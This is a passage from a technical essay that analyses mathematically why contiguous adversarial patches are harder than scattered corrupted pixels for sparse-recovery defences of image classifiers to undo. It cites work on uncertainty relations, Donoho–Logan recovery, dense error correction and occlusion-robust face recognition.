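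If the attacker can change only a fixed number of pixels, the guarantee allows more coefficients on larger images. With t = 1, it allows k up to n/27, which is 29 coefficients on an MNIST digit, 1,858 on a 224 × 224 image and 38,836 on a 1,024 × 1,024 image. Dhaliwal and Hambrook used this by enlarging small photographs before attacking one pixel.

A photograph taken at higher resolution, unlike an enlarged one, contains more detail, and k has to grow with it. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) cites earlier measurements in which the strength of the waves in natural images falls off as the inverse square of their frequency. If strength means energy, we can use this to estimate how fast k grows. Divide the frequencies into bands, each running from one frequency to twice that frequency. Each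 band contains about four times as many waves as the band below it, and each wave has about a quarter of the energy, so every band has about the same total energy. Doubling the side of the image adds one more band, which has as much energy as each of the earlier ones but about three times as many coefficients as all of them together.

Under this rule, a defender who keeps the lowest frequencies needs roughly 300 coefficients to capture 90% of the energy in a 28 × 28 image, leaving aside average brightness. A 224 × 224 image needs roughly 12,000 and a 1,024 × 1,024 image roughly 190,000. The share of coefficients needed falls from about 39% to 24% to 18%. These estimates are for an average scene, and a defender who chose the largest coefficients of each image would need fewer. They help make sense of the remark by Bafna and colleagues that images become less sparse in Fourier bases as they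 grow, which is right for the number of coefficients. As a share of the total, large images are if anything a little sparser.

An experiment in *Generalized sampling* (2013) also supports this. It reconstructs a picture of a wristwatch at increasing resolutions, each time from 5% of the frequency samples. The higher the resolution, the closer the result comes to the one from the full set, although the number of samples in that 5% also grows.

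### How many coefficients photographs need

For a single bad pixel, the guarantee holds only if k is below 3.7% of n. Published figures for large images are all above 3.7%, though they measure somewhat different things.

*Compressed Sensing, ASBSR-method of image sampling and reconstruction* (2017) reports that ordinary pixel grids used 2.5 to 10 times as many samples as its test images needed. Between 10% and 40% of the samples would therefore have been enough, or roughly 5,000 to 20,000 numbers for a 224 × 224 image.

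Classifiers can work without a fully faithful image. Some take frequency coefficients as input instead of pixels, computed by applying the cosine transform to small blocks, as JPEG does. A "channel" is one frequency collected from all the blocks. The survey *Efficient High-Resolution Deep Learning* (2022) describes a scheme that drops up to 87.5% of the channels with little or no loss of accuracy. The remaining eighth would be 6,272 coefficients for each colour component of a 224 × 224 image. In *CNNs for JPEGs* (2020), a network that used the 32 lowest of the 64 frequencies in each colour component was 1.96% less accurate on a subset of ImageNet than the ordinary pixel-based network.

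These are upper limits on what a classifier needs, because the networks received the same frequencies for every image, whereas iterative hard thresholding can pick different ones each time, and a network might tolerate heavier compression. The number of coefficients needed also depends on the scene. Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021), in *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, counted the coefficients that hold 99.98% of an image's energy and observed that cluttered pictures have larger coefficients in all directions. Still, k would have to fall from 6,272 to 1,858 before the theorem covered one bad pixel, and to 46 before it covered 40 bad pixels. Bafna and colleagues expected a "non trivial loss" from training on compressed images of this size, so they did not try to compress ImageNet photographs for their patch experiment and used a network trained on the originals.

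Switching to wavelets does not restore the guarantee. A wavelet is a short ripple confined to one part of the picture, so it can describe an edge with fewer coefficients than waves that cross the whole image. *Structure dependent sampling in compressed sensing* (2015) shows a 1,024 × 1,024 image rebuilt from the largest 6% of its wavelet coefficients, which is still about 63,000 of them. Both recovery papers say that their methods extend to wavelets. The algorithm does, but the guarantee no longer covers any case, because the finest wavelets have all their energy in a few pixels. The finest Haar wavelets, which are the simplest kind, cover four pixels each, so c is n/4. The condition then becomes 27kt/4 < 1, which no k and t can satisfy at any image size.

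### Recovery block by block

Another remedy for large images, suggested by Bafna and colleagues, is to cut the image into blocks, run the recovery algorithm on each one separately, and train the classifier on images compressed in the same way. A whole photograph may need thousands of waves, but most small pieces of it are simple. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the example of an 8 × 8 block that straddles a sharp edge, a hard case for smooth waves. The four lowest frequencies hold 83.1% of the block's energy, and the lowest 16 of the 64 hold 92.4%. The remedy assumes that the corrupted pixels are well distributed across the blocks, which Bafna and colleagues call a mild assumption.

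A 224 × 224 image has 28 × 28 = 784 blocks of this size. If an attacker scatters 5,027 pixels evenly, each block gets six or seven. If the pixels fall at random, the average is the same, but the worst block will usually have about 15.

Bafna and colleagues' recovery result does not apply to each block once the constants are filled in, although they write that it would. A block has n = 64, so even with c = 1 the product kt can be at most 2, and six bad pixels rule out every k. With the cosine transform, even one coefficient and one bad pixel exceed the limit. Larger blocks do not help, because a tenth of the pixels in each block is still corrupted, and the cap of 0.37 on k depends only on that fraction.

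The prospects for scattered corruption are better in practice. With k = 4 and t = 6, the ratio kt/n in a block is 0.38, compared with 1.02 in the MNIST test with 20 changed pixels, where the correction worked fairly well. The ratio is only a rough guide to difficulty, and Bafna and colleagues report no test of the block method, but it is reasonable to expect some success against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

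By contrast, a disc of 5,027 pixels centred on a corner between blocks covers 60 blocks completely and overwrites, on average, about 42 of the 64 pixels in another 28. The other 696 blocks are undamaged.

| Arrangement of 5,027 bad pixels | Blocks with no damage | Blocks partly damaged | Blocks wiped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 0 | 784 | 0 |
| One disc, 80 pixels across | 696 | 28 | 60 |

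When the disc covers a block completely, no original pixels remain, so an algorithm that looks only at that block has no data to reconstruct it from, however simple the block was. Raising t to 64 there only lets the algorithm treat every pixel as corrupted. The 696 clean blocks need no repair, but a defender who sets t = 6 for every block will still treat the six pixels in each that fit the estimate worst as corrupted, and these may be real edges or texture.

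Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that the block-wise approach may fail when most of the corruption lies in a few blocks, because those blocks then have too many bad pixels to recover. They describe the 80-pixel patch as "larger than our algorithm can tolerate".

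## Why the same number of bad pixels is harder to undo in one place

The recovery condition, 27ckt/n < 1, depends on how many pixels are bad, not on where they are, so a patch fails it exactly when the same number of scattered pixels would. In practice, the patch is harder to undo. If an attacker overwrites every third pixel of every third row of a cloudy sky, each bad pixel still has good neighbours that show roughly what it was. If the same number of bad pixels form one square, the square could hide a whole cloud, and the rest of the picture may show no sign of it.

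### How much of an image fits on the bad pixels

Fix a set of k frequencies and a set of t bad pixels. Among all images built from those frequencies, find the one with the largest fraction of its length on the bad pixels, and call that fraction Δ:

Δ = max ‖x on the bad pixels‖ / ‖x‖.

Δ² is then the largest share of energy that an image made of these waves can have on these pixels. Riegler and Bölcskei (2018) call any upper bound on Δ an "uncertainty relation" in *Uncertainty Relations and Sparse Signal Recovery*. If the bound is below 1, no image made of these waves can have all its energy on these pixels.

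A Fourier wave is equally strong at every pixel, so each of the k waves has exactly t/n of its energy on the bad pixels, wherever they are. The k shares add up to kt/n. Replacing the waves with any other k mutually perpendicular images built from them leaves this total unchanged. The largest share cannot exceed the total, which gives the general bound

Δ ≤ √(kt/n).

It also cannot be smaller than the average share, so Δ is at least √(t/n). Moving the bad pixels changes how the total is divided, but not the total itself. The defender is best off when all k shares are equal, and worst off when a few images have nearly all their energy on the bad pixels.

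The general bound is the overlap bound used in the recovery theorem, with c = 1. But once iterative hard thresholding has found the right frequencies and pixels, its speed depends on Δ itself, which was 1/√8 for the eight-pixel row.

Suppose Δ is close to 1, and let b be the image that attains it. A clean image x and the image x + b then hardly differ outside the bad pixels. If an attacker overwrites those pixels with the same content in both images, the results are almost identical, whatever that content is. A photograph is only approximately a sum of k waves, so the slight difference on the good pixels could just as well be fine detail in the scene, and no method can determine whether b was part of the original.

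### A ninth of the pixels, arranged in two ways

Suppose an attacker changes exactly a ninth of the pixels in a 225 × 225 image, so n = 50,625 and t = 5,625. If the clean image contains only the 7 × 7 lowest frequencies, which have at most three full cycles across the picture and three down it, then k = 49 and kt/n is 5.4. The general bound allows Δ to be as large as 2.3, which is uninformative because Δ is a fraction and can never exceed 1.

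Suppose first that the bad pixels form a grid, every third pixel in both directions. Squaring the brightness of an image built from the 49 waves gives a picture whose waves have at most six cycles in either direction. Each of these waves except the constant averages to zero, both over the whole picture and over the grid. The average squared brightness on the bad pixels therefore equals the average over the whole image, so the bad pixels, a ninth of the total, carry exactly a ninth of the energy. This is true of every such image, so Δ² = 1/9 and Δ = 1/3.

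Now put the same 5,625 pixels in a 75 × 75 square. Both the square and the set of frequencies split into a horizontal and a vertical part, so it is enough to solve the problem for one row and square the answer. The row has 225 pixels, 75 of them bad and adjacent, and seven waves. The largest share is the largest eigenvalue of a 7 × 7 matrix whose entry for frequencies j and l is

sin(π(j − l)/3) / (225 sin(π(j − l)/225)),

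with 1/3 on the diagonal. That eigenvalue is 0.994, and its square is 0.988. So some image made of the 49 lowest waves has 98.8% of its energy inside the square.

| Lowest frequencies | kt/n | Largest share, every third pixel | Largest share, 75 × 75 square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 0.1 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 3 × 3 | 1.0 | 11.1% | 63.7% |
| 5 × 5 | 2.8 | 11.1% | 92.3% |
| 7 × 7 | 5.4 | 11.1% | 98.8% |
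| 9 × 9 | 9.0 | 11.1% | 99.8% |

With 49 waves, the shares of energy on the bad pixels add up to 5.4 in both arrangements. On the grid, each of the 49 shares is one ninth. In the square, four perpendicular images each have more than three quarters of their energy on the bad pixels, and many others have almost none there. By a rough estimate, the largest share for a random scatter of 5,625 pixels is near 13%, much closer to the grid than to the square.

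The image with the 98.8% share is a soft round glow, like one from a lamp or a patch of mist. If its centre is 100 grey levels bright on the 0 to 255 scale, it changes the pixels outside the square by 1.9 levels on average (root mean square), and by at most 14 levels right beside the edge. The photograph's own detail can hide a change this small, although random camera noise of the same strength would not, because noise averages out over the 45,000 good pixels. Outside the square, the glow has a length of about 400 grey levels. A photograph with a typical brightness of 120 has a total length of 27,000, so a tail of one tenth has a length of 2,700. A method that tolerates a tail of this size has to accept the picture both with and without the glow.

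On the grid, the same glow would leave 94% of its length on good pixels. The difference also affects iterative hard thresholding, even when the image has no tail. After the algorithm has identified all the bad pixels and all the waves, it still needs about 400 passes to reduce the glow's part of the error tenfold when the damage is a square, compared with two or three when it is the grid.

### A check against prolate spheroidal functions

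The continuous version of this problem is older than digital images. Slepian and Pollak (1961) asked which signal, among those with no frequency above W, has the largest share of its energy in an interval of length T. The solutions are the prolate spheroidal functions, already known to mathematicians from a differential equation in physics, and the largest share depends only on c′ = πWT. (The prime distinguishes it from the c of the recovery theorem.)

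The seven frequencies in the row run from −3 to 3 cycles per 225 pixels. Treated as a continuous band, they cover −3.5 to 3.5, so c′ is 3.67 for an interval of 75 pixels. Published tables give a largest share of 0.976 for c′ = 3 and 0.996 for c′ = 4. At 3.67 the share is 0.992, which squares to 98.5%. This differs slightly from 98.8% because a continuous band replaces the seven separate waves. A round patch does not split into a horizontal and a vertical part, but *Prolate Spheroidal Wave Functions, Fourier Analysis and Uncertainty* (1964) extended the theory to several dimensions.

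The table above also fits a formula for how fast the outside share shrinks as the image gains waves. Barnett (2020) quotes it from Slepian's later work in *How exponentially ill-conditioned are contiguous submatrices of the Fourier matrix?*. When the good pixels in a row far outnumber the waves, each additional wave divides the smallest outside share by roughly cot²(πα/4), where α is the fraction of good pixels. Here α is 2/3, so one extra wave should divide the share by about 3, and two by about 9. In the row, the share falls from 3.9% with five waves to 0.58% with seven and 0.08% with nine. The first two extra waves divide it by about 6.7 and the next two by about 7.6, which is closer to the predicted 9.

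A real photograph needs far more than 49 waves. In the estimate for an image of nearly this size, keeping 90% of the energy took roughly 12,000 low frequencies, or about 110 × 110. That range includes waves that differ by 75 cycles, which look the same on a grid of every third pixel, so Δ² for the grid rises from 11% to 44%. Any image made from these frequencies still has more than half its energy on good pixels. When the bad pixels form a square instead, more than a thousand perpendicular images have at least 98% of their energy on the bad pixels.

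### Counting bad pixels in a window

Computing eigenvalues for every possible arrangement is impractical, and a simpler measure captures most of the effect. Slide a window of length λ along a row, and let N(λ) be the largest number of bad pixels it ever contains. The Nyquist density is N(λ)/λ, the fullest the window can get. For k consecutive frequencies, Riegler and Bölcskei prove that

Δ² ≤ ((k − 1)/n + 1/λ) N(λ)

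for every window length up to n. The proof uses the large sieve, a family of inequalities from number theory. It improves on a result of Donoho and Logan.

If every third pixel in a row of 225 is bad, a window of length 3 never contains more than one bad pixel. The bound for seven waves is then 6/225 + 1/3 = 0.36, close to the exact value of 0.333. Squaring for two dimensions gives a bound of 13%, compared with an exact value of 11.1% and a general bound of 540%. If the 75 bad pixels are instead in a single run, every window within the run is completely full, and the bound exceeds 1 for any window length λ. The exact value is 0.994, so no valid bound could be much below 1.

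Riegler and Bölcskei also give an exact value for t evenly spaced pixels. If t divides n and the image uses t consecutive frequencies, then Δ is √(t/n), by the same averaging argument as for the grid. The general bound is t/√n, which is √t times larger. For 75 evenly spaced pixels and 75 waves in the row, the exact value is 0.58 and the general bound is 5.

### Donoho and Logan's recovery theorem

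A low density also allows exact recovery when the defender does not know which pixels are bad. The defender chooses the signal in the permitted frequency band with the smallest sum of absolute differences from the observed signal. Suppose a candidate differs from the true signal by a nonzero h. Choosing it instead of the true signal increases the sum by the total of |h| on the good pixels, where the observed signal is correct, and reduces it by at most the total of |h| on the bad pixels. If every nonzero h in the band has less than half of its absolute sum on the bad pixels, every such candidate has a larger sum than the true signal. This holds however large the corruption is, so the attacker cannot prevent recovery by making the bad pixels more extreme.

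Band-limited signals obey this rule of one half when the noise density is low enough. Donoho and Logan (1992), in *Signal recovery and the large sieve*, proved that a band-limited signal can be reconstructed perfectly if the noise has Nyquist density below 1/π, about 32%, measured over windows half as long as the signal's shortest wavelength. Abreu and Speckbacher, in *Deterministic guarantees for L1-reconstruction*, give the inequality behind this result. The share of the absolute sum on the bad set is at most π/2 times the density, so a density below 1/π keeps the share below one half.

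Husain and Littmann (2024), in *Concentration inequalities for Paley–Wiener spaces*, state the condition for other window lengths. If τ is the highest frequency and δ the length of the window, a density below

sin(πτδ) / (2πτδ)

is enough, as long as τδ is below 1. A window of half the shortest wavelength gives 1/π, and shorter windows bring the limit closer to 1/2. For square windows in two dimensions, the corresponding limit is half the square of sin(πτδ)/(πτδ).

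In the 225 × 225 example, these formulas allow almost ninety times as many bad pixels when they are evenly spread as when they form a single square. The highest frequency is three cycles per 225 pixels, so the shortest wavelength is 75 pixels. For corruption that repeats every three pixels in both directions, a 3 × 3 window gives a limit of 49.7%. Four bad pixels in every nine are within that limit, which makes 22,500 in the whole picture. For a single square, the best window is 37.5 pixels wide and the limit is 20.3% of the window's area, or 285 pixels. The theorem therefore covers a square of at most 16 × 16, or 256 pixels.

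The comparison is only a guide to finite images, because Donoho and Logan's theorem concerns signals on an unbounded line. Riegler and Bölcskei know of no finite counterpart to its inequality for absolute sums. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so a square of 17 × 17 pixels may well be recoverable. The defender also has to know the frequency band in advance. For the 110 × 110 frequencies of a photograph, the same formula allows only a square less than one pixel wide, so the theorem does not guarantee recovery from real patches on detailed scenes.

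### Why the frequencies matter too

Evenly spaced bad pixels can also be hard to undo. *Robust Uncertainty Principles* (Candes, Romberg and Tao, 2004) gives the example of a comb, a row of equally tall, evenly spaced spikes. If the row's length is a perfect square and the spacing is its square root, the comb's Fourier transform is another comb. In a row of 225 pixels, 15 spikes at every fifteenth pixel are a sum of 15 waves at every fifteenth frequency. If exactly those pixels are bad, a picture made of those waves can be zero at every other pixel, and Δ is 1.

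| Bad pixels in a row of 225 | Frequencies in the image | Largest share of energy on the bad pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 15, evenly spaced | 15 lowest | 6.7% |
| 15, evenly spaced | every fifteenth | 100% |
| 15, in one run | every fifteenth | 6.7% |
| 15, in one run | 15 lowest | 78% |

In all four rows kt/n is 1, but the general bound is exact only in the second. If an image is made of evenly spaced frequencies, a run of bad pixels does no more harm than an even grid of bad pixels does to an image made of the lowest frequencies. Clustered bad pixels are dangerous when the image's frequencies are also clustered, as they are in photographs. An attacker could do better with scattered pixels than with a patch if the image is unusual, such as the bright lines that every recovery method failed to restore in the earlier example.

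The second and fourth rows also fail in different ways. With the comb, two clean images can agree on every good pixel, so even perfect measurements cannot separate them. With a run of bad pixels and consecutive frequencies, this cannot happen if at least k pixels are good. Shah and Urschel (2026), in *On the exponential rate of the condition number of Fourier submatrices*, note that the equations linking consecutive frequencies to any choice of equally many pixels have a unique solution. In exact arithmetic, then, the glow in the 75 × 75 square can be distinguished from corruption of a known square, but solving the equations greatly magnifies small errors.

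Shah and Urschel calculate the worst case for a row of n pixels with k consecutive frequencies, such as the lowest ones, and exactly k good pixels. No arrangement magnifies errors exponentially more than one in which the good pixels form a single run, which means that the bad ones do too. If half of the pixels are good and the image uses half of the frequencies, the magnification grows like 1.79ⁿ. For n = 225 that is about 10⁵⁶, so on any ordinary computer a rounding error in the last digit would overwhelm the answer. This is the closest that theory comes to showing that damage in one place is the worst kind, though the result applies to a single row with only as many good pixels as frequencies.

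If n is a prime number, the comb disappears as well. Candes and colleagues use a theorem of Tao's which implies that, for prime n, a nonzero sum of k waves can be zero outside t pixels only if k + t is greater than n. Whether the original image is uniquely determined then depends only on the counts, and the arrangement affects only how much errors are magnified. But a prime length helps a defender little with real photographs, since magnifying errors by 10⁵⁶ is no better than an exact tie.

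### Recovery from random corruption of almost every pixel

Candes and colleagues point out that neither the comb nor the long run occurs for most sets of pixels and frequencies. Theorems about random supports rely on this, so they allow for much more corruption than the worst-case results do.

*Dense Error Correction via ℓ1-Minimization* (Wright and Ma, 2008) starts from the observation that a face recognition method kept working when more than 60% of the pixels were randomly corrupted. Wright and Ma model the corrupted image as y = Ax + e, where the clean image Ax is a combination of reference images (the columns of A) and e is the corruption. They find x and e by basis pursuit. For any fixed fraction of bad pixels below 100%, the probability of exact recovery tends to 1 as the image grows.

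The theorem assumes that the references are random Gaussian vectors clustered tightly around a common mean, as images of faces roughly are. Waves do not fit this model. The theorem also assumes that the weights in x are never negative and that the number of nonzero weights grows more slowly than the number of pixels. The positions of the errors are uniformly random, so every set of pixels of a given size is equally likely to be corrupted. The signs of the errors, meaning whether each bad pixel becomes brighter or darker, are also uniformly random. The errors can be of any size.

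Nguyen and Tran (2011), in *Exact recoverability from dense corrupted observations via L1 minimization*, obtained a similar result for waves. Their theorem covers any basis in which no wave has much of its energy in one pixel, including the Fourier and cosine bases. If the defender sees all n pixels, it requires

n ≥ C c² k (log n)²,

where c is the constant from the recovery theorem and C is a fixed number that they do not specify. A weighted form of basis pursuit then recovers the image exactly, with probability at least 1 minus a constant over n, even when about 90% of the pixels are bad. (They derive the 90% from a second theorem that includes another unspecified constant, so "a large fixed fraction" is a safer reading.) The positions of the errors are again uniformly random. The signs of the image's coefficients are random too, but Nguyen and Tran regard this as a convenience of the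 proof and say that they can remove it for the Fourier basis.

This requires the image to be very sparse. For n = 50,625, the square of log n is 117. Even if C were 1, k could be at most 431 with the Fourier transform and 26 with the two-dimensional cosine transform, far below the thousands that a photograph needs.

Random damage to 90% of the pixels is easier to undo than a patch covering 11% because of where the good pixels are. Only about 5,000 good pixels survive the random damage, but they are spread across the whole picture, typically a few pixels apart, and every low-frequency wave passes through many of them. The patch leaves 45,000 good pixels, but none inside a hole 75 pixels wide.

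A patch violates the assumption that bad pixels fall at random positions. The chance that a random set of 5,625 pixels forms any of the 22,801 possible 75 × 75 squares is less than one in 10⁷⁶⁰⁰. Nguyen and Tran's theorem allows a failure probability on the order of one in n, so recovery could fail for every square without contradicting it. The signs of the errors are not random either. Wright and Ma's theorem assumes that each bad pixel is equally likely to be brightened or darkened, but an attacker who pastes a black square over a bright wall darkens all 5,625.

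## How contiguity also limits the attacker

A patch violates the assumptions behind the theorems on random damage, but it also removes nearly all of the attacker's choice over which pixels to change. In a 224 × 224 image, a disc 80 pixels across (the size of the toaster patch) or an 80 × 80 square has only 145 × 145 = 21,025 possible positions. The disc covers 5,027 pixels, and an attacker who could change any 5,027 pixels would have about 10⁷⁰⁹⁰ ways to choose them. A defender can therefore test every possible position of the patch, which no computer could do for every set of scattered pixels.

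It takes 15 bits to specify the disc's position and about 23,600 to specify a free choice of pixels. The colours take another 120,648 bits in either case (5,027 pixels, three channels, eight bits each). The patch attacker therefore has much less choice over which pixels to damage, but the same choice over their colours.

Knowing only that the damage is connected would help the defender much less. For example, a comb of thin lines could contain 2,514 pixels, with two empty rows between neighbouring teeth. About 4,900 pixels touch the teeth, and attaching any 2,513 of them gives a connected region of 5,027 pixels, so this comb alone yields more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰ regions. The short list of 21,025 depends on the defender knowing the patch's shape and size, or at least assuming that it is compact.

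### Why fewer possible supports allow more errors

The argument is easiest to follow once the image is out of the way. Take Wright and Ma's model again, y = Ax + e, with k known pictures as the columns of A. Choose a matrix B whose rows are perpendicular to all those pictures. Then BA = 0, and

By = BAx + Be = Be.

This leaves n − k measurements of the corruption alone. Zhou, Wagner and colleagues (2009) use this step in *Face Recognition With Contiguous Occlusion Using Markov Random Fields* to explain why knowing the support should help.

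The defender can work out e from Be if B keeps different corruptions apart, which the restricted isometry property guarantees. Suppose B is random and has M rows. For one given support of t pixels, the chance that B distorts some length too much is at most about Cᵗe⁻ᵃᴹ, where C and a are constants. For D supports, the chance that B fails on at least one of them is at most D times as large. It stays small if M is at least a constant multiple of

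t + log D.

The ordinary restricted isometry property has to hold for every set of t pixels, so D is enormous. Cevher, Duarte and colleagues, in *Sparse Signal Recovery Using Markov Random Fields*, count only the likely sets. Their probabilistic version requires B to nearly preserve the length of a randomly drawn sparse signal with probability at least 1 − ε, and D is the size of the smallest collection of supports that covers all but a fraction ε of the draws. An attacker does not choose positions at random, but for a patch of known shape the collection can include every position, so the attacker cannot pick one that the guarantee leaves out.

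For the disc, t + log D is 5,027 + 10 = 5,037. For free pixels it is 5,027 + 16,327 = 21,354, about four times larger. By the same formula, enough measurements for 5,027 free errors are also enough for a disc of about 21,300 pixels. The unknown constant cancels in this comparison, but both figures are upper limits on the number of measurements needed.

Cevher and colleagues found a similar reduction in measurements in practice. Their test image had 100 × 100 pixels, of which 1,740 were nonzero and clustered. An algorithm that favours clusters needed about 1.7 measurements per nonzero pixel to reconstruct the image nearly perfectly, and a standard algorithm needed about 4.

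Recovery algorithms need only a small change to use this information. In *Model-Based Compressive Sensing*, Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues (2008) replace the step that keeps the largest entries with one that keeps the best set of entries the model allows. In iterative hard thresholding for a patched image, the second line of each pass would then keep the square with the most energy instead of the t largest differences. They also show that when errors fill K of N blocks, each with J entries, the number of measurements needed grows as JK + K log(N/K) instead of JK log(N/K). The disc in the earlier block example touched 88 of 784 blocks of 64 pixels. Leaving constants aside, the two formulas give about 5,800 and 12,300 measurements for that case, whether or not the 88 blocks are neighbours.

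These savings all assume random measurements, which a defender who describes images with waves does not have. If the clean image consists of the 49 lowest waves of a 225 × 225 picture, the measurements By are the other 50,576 frequency coefficients. A soft glow confined to a 75 × 75 square has 98.8% of its energy in the 49 waves (this is Δ² from the previous section), so the measurements contain only 1.2% of it. Knowing exactly where the square is would not make the glow any easier for the defender to see. Contiguity therefore helps the defender far more with finding the damage than with reconstructing what was underneath. For a classifier, finding the damage may be enough, as work on face recognition suggested well before the adversarial toaster patch.

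### Face recognition that ignores pixel positions

*Robust Face Recognition via Sparse Representation*, by Wright, Yang and colleagues, describes the method that led to the observation behind Wright and Ma's theorem on dense errors. The method puts photographs of all the known people into the matrix A, uses basis pursuit to split a new photograph y into Ax and an error e, and names the person whose photographs best reproduce y. It treats a scarf and scattered bad pixels the same way, as errors in a limited number of pixels.

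In the results that Zhou and colleagues quote, the method recognised more than 90% of faces in the Yale B database with up to 70% of the pixels randomly corrupted. When a single block covered part of the face, accuracy stayed above 90% only up to 40% coverage. The method did worse still on real disguises in the AR database, recognising 87% of people in sunglasses, which hide about 30% of the image, and 59.5% of people in scarves, which hide roughly half.

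The method doesn't use the order of the pixels, so shuffling the pixels of every photograph in the same way would give exactly the same answers. Adjacency itself therefore cannot explain the drop. The more likely cause, which also explains the glow in the square, is that a block hides whole features and that a mixture of other faces can partly imitate the pixels that replace them.

Wright and colleagues cut the picture into blocks and treated each one separately, which raised the scores to 97.5% for sunglasses and 93.5% for scarves. Zhou and colleagues object that a fixed grid suits only some occlusions and that treating small blocks independently is unlikely to work well with large databases.

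### A model in which bad pixels have bad neighbours

Zhou and colleagues assume only that bad pixels tend to adjoin, and nothing about the number, size, shape, colour or position of the occluded regions. They mark each pixel with sᵢ = 1 if it is bad and −1 if it is good, and give every possible marking the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(λ Σ sᵢsⱼ),

where the sum runs over pairs of adjacent pixels. This is the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets, and the simplest kind of Markov random field, a model in which each pixel depends directly only on its neighbours. Two neighbours with the same mark contribute λ and two with different marks contribute −λ, so each unit of border between good and bad pixels divides the probability by e²ᵏ with k = λ. At λ = 3 that is a factor of about 400. A 75 × 75 square has 300 units of border, while the same 5,625 pixels spread out as every third pixel in both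 directions have 22,500. The comb from the start of this section is connected but has a long border, so the model finds it improbable too. Two compact blocks are almost as probable as one.

The other half of the evidence comes from the picture, where the method compares each pixel's error with a threshold τ, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If the error is above τ, marking the pixel bad instead of good adds log(1/τ) to the log-probability of the marking. If the error is below τ, marking the pixel bad subtracts twice that amount. Zhou and colleagues start with τ = 0.17, where log(1/τ) is 1.8.

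At λ = 3, marking a lone pixel with a large error as bad raises the score by 1.8, but its four borders lower the score by 24, so the method leaves it marked good. If a pixel deep inside a scarf happens to match the face, marking it good would raise the score by 3.5, but its four borders would again lower it by 24, so it stays marked bad. Marking a square of large errors as bad raises the score only if the square's side is at least 14 pixels. The λ that helps with a scarf therefore also makes the method leave finely scattered errors marked good.

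For each known person, the algorithm starts with every pixel marked good and alternates two steps:

1. It drops the bad pixels and fits the rest with a combination of that person's photographs, using no negative weights and making the sum of absolute errors as small as possible.
2. It computes the error at every pixel, including the dropped ones, and finds the most probable marking.

A graph cut solves the second step exactly, even though m pixels have 2ᵐ possible markings. The algorithm links neighbouring pixels in a network, links every pixel to two terminals, "good" and "bad", and finds the lowest-weight set of links whose removal separates the terminals. As it runs, it lowers τ by 0.03 at a time until the number of good pixels drops sharply. The markings usually stop changing after five or six rounds. The algorithm then picks the person with the smallest score, which is the error over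 the good pixels divided by the square of the number of good pixels. This score favours explanations that need little occlusion. The algorithm took about 0.3 seconds per known person on a 2009 computer.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 303 photographs (96 × 84 pixels) of 38 people, covering a randomly placed block of each photograph with a picture of a baboon. Recognition accuracy was 100% up to 60% coverage, 99.7% at 70%, 88.5% at 80% and 40.3% at 90%. At 70% coverage, every other method they tried scored below 50%, including the one that ignores pixel positions. They say people can barely recognise a face when a block hides more than 60% of it.

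### How much of the gain came from adjacency

Favouring contiguous regions helps less than you might expect from the headline figures, at least on large pictures. Setting λ to zero removes this preference, so the algorithm discards every pixel whose error exceeds τ. At 80% coverage, this lowered recognition by only about 8 percentage points. On scarf images of 83 × 60 pixels, recognition was 95.0% with λ = 0 and 97.5% with λ = 3. Most of the improvement on these images came from discarding high-error pixels and fitting again.

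Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2012) took that route in *Regularized Robust Coding for Face Recognition* without using adjacency. They point out that minimising the sum of absolute errors amounts to assuming that the errors follow a Laplace distribution, and that occluded faces produce many more very large errors than this distribution predicts. Their method treats pixel errors as independent and gives pixels with large errors a weight close to zero. They report much better results than earlier sparse methods for both occlusion and scattered corruption.

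Using adjacency helped when there were few pixels. After Zhou and colleagues shrank the scarf images to 13 × 9 pixels, their method still recognised 88% of people at the best setting, λ = 2, but 34 percentage points fewer at λ = 0. This is consistent with the formula t + log D, because a short list of supports reduces the number of measurements needed, which matters less for a large photograph that already has more than enough.

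A strong preference for neighbours has a price as well. With 80% of the image under many 8 × 8 blocks, recognition was 96.0% at λ = 2, 85.2% at λ = 3 and 29.7% at the largest value in the test. Photographs taken in ordinary indoor and outdoor light showed another cost:

| Test photographs | Ignoring positions | Favouring adjacent bad pixels (λ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| No occlusion | 99.4% | 91.4% |
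| Eyeglasses | 98.3% | 90.9% |
| Sunglasses | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Hats | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| Other disguises | 37.8% | 43.6% |

The new method was worse on faces with little or no occlusion. Some of the failures on faces with hats and disguises came from misaligned photographs, even though Zhou and colleagues had aligned each test image to the photographs of the right person. A real system could not do that.

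The 80% figure is not a measure of security, mainly because none of these occlusions was meant to deceive. The baboon image resembles nobody in the database, but an attacker could cover 80% of a face with the matching part of another known person's photograph. The algorithm would then fit that person well on four fifths of the pixels. Because it favors the explanation with the fewest bad pixels, it would very probably name the wrong person. The scarves accidentally caused a mild version of this problem. The algorithm matched the dark scarf to very dim photographs of some people who were not in the picture, and marked the visible face as the occlusion. Zhou and colleagues had to add a penalty for such dim fits.

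### Which attacker needs fewer pixels

A free attacker can also choose a patch, so they never need more pixels than an attacker limited to one. How many fewer they need depends on where the influential pixels are. Suppose eight pixels in a row can push a classifier toward the wrong label by 1, 6, 1, 2, 7, 1, 5 and 2 units, and that their effects add up. A free attacker gets 18 units from three pixels (6 + 7 + 5). An attacker who must change adjacent pixels gets at most 13 units from three, and needs six to reach 18.

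Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, ran both kinds of attack against the same networks, with full access to them. One keeps down the number of changed pixels. The other keeps down how many small overlapping windows contain a changed pixel, which pulls the changes into clusters. Both fooled the networks every time. The table gives the average number of pixels each attack changed.

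| Network | Label the attacker wants | Free pixels | Clustered pixels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | any wrong one | 6 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | the least likely | 16 | 52 | 3.3 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | any wrong one | 98 | 666 | 6.8 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | the least likely | 396 | 1,957 | 4.9 |
| ViT-s16 (a transformer), ImageNet | any wrong one | 211 | 860 | 4.1 |
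| ViT-s16 (a transformer), ImageNet | the least likely | 501 | 2,644 | 5.3 |

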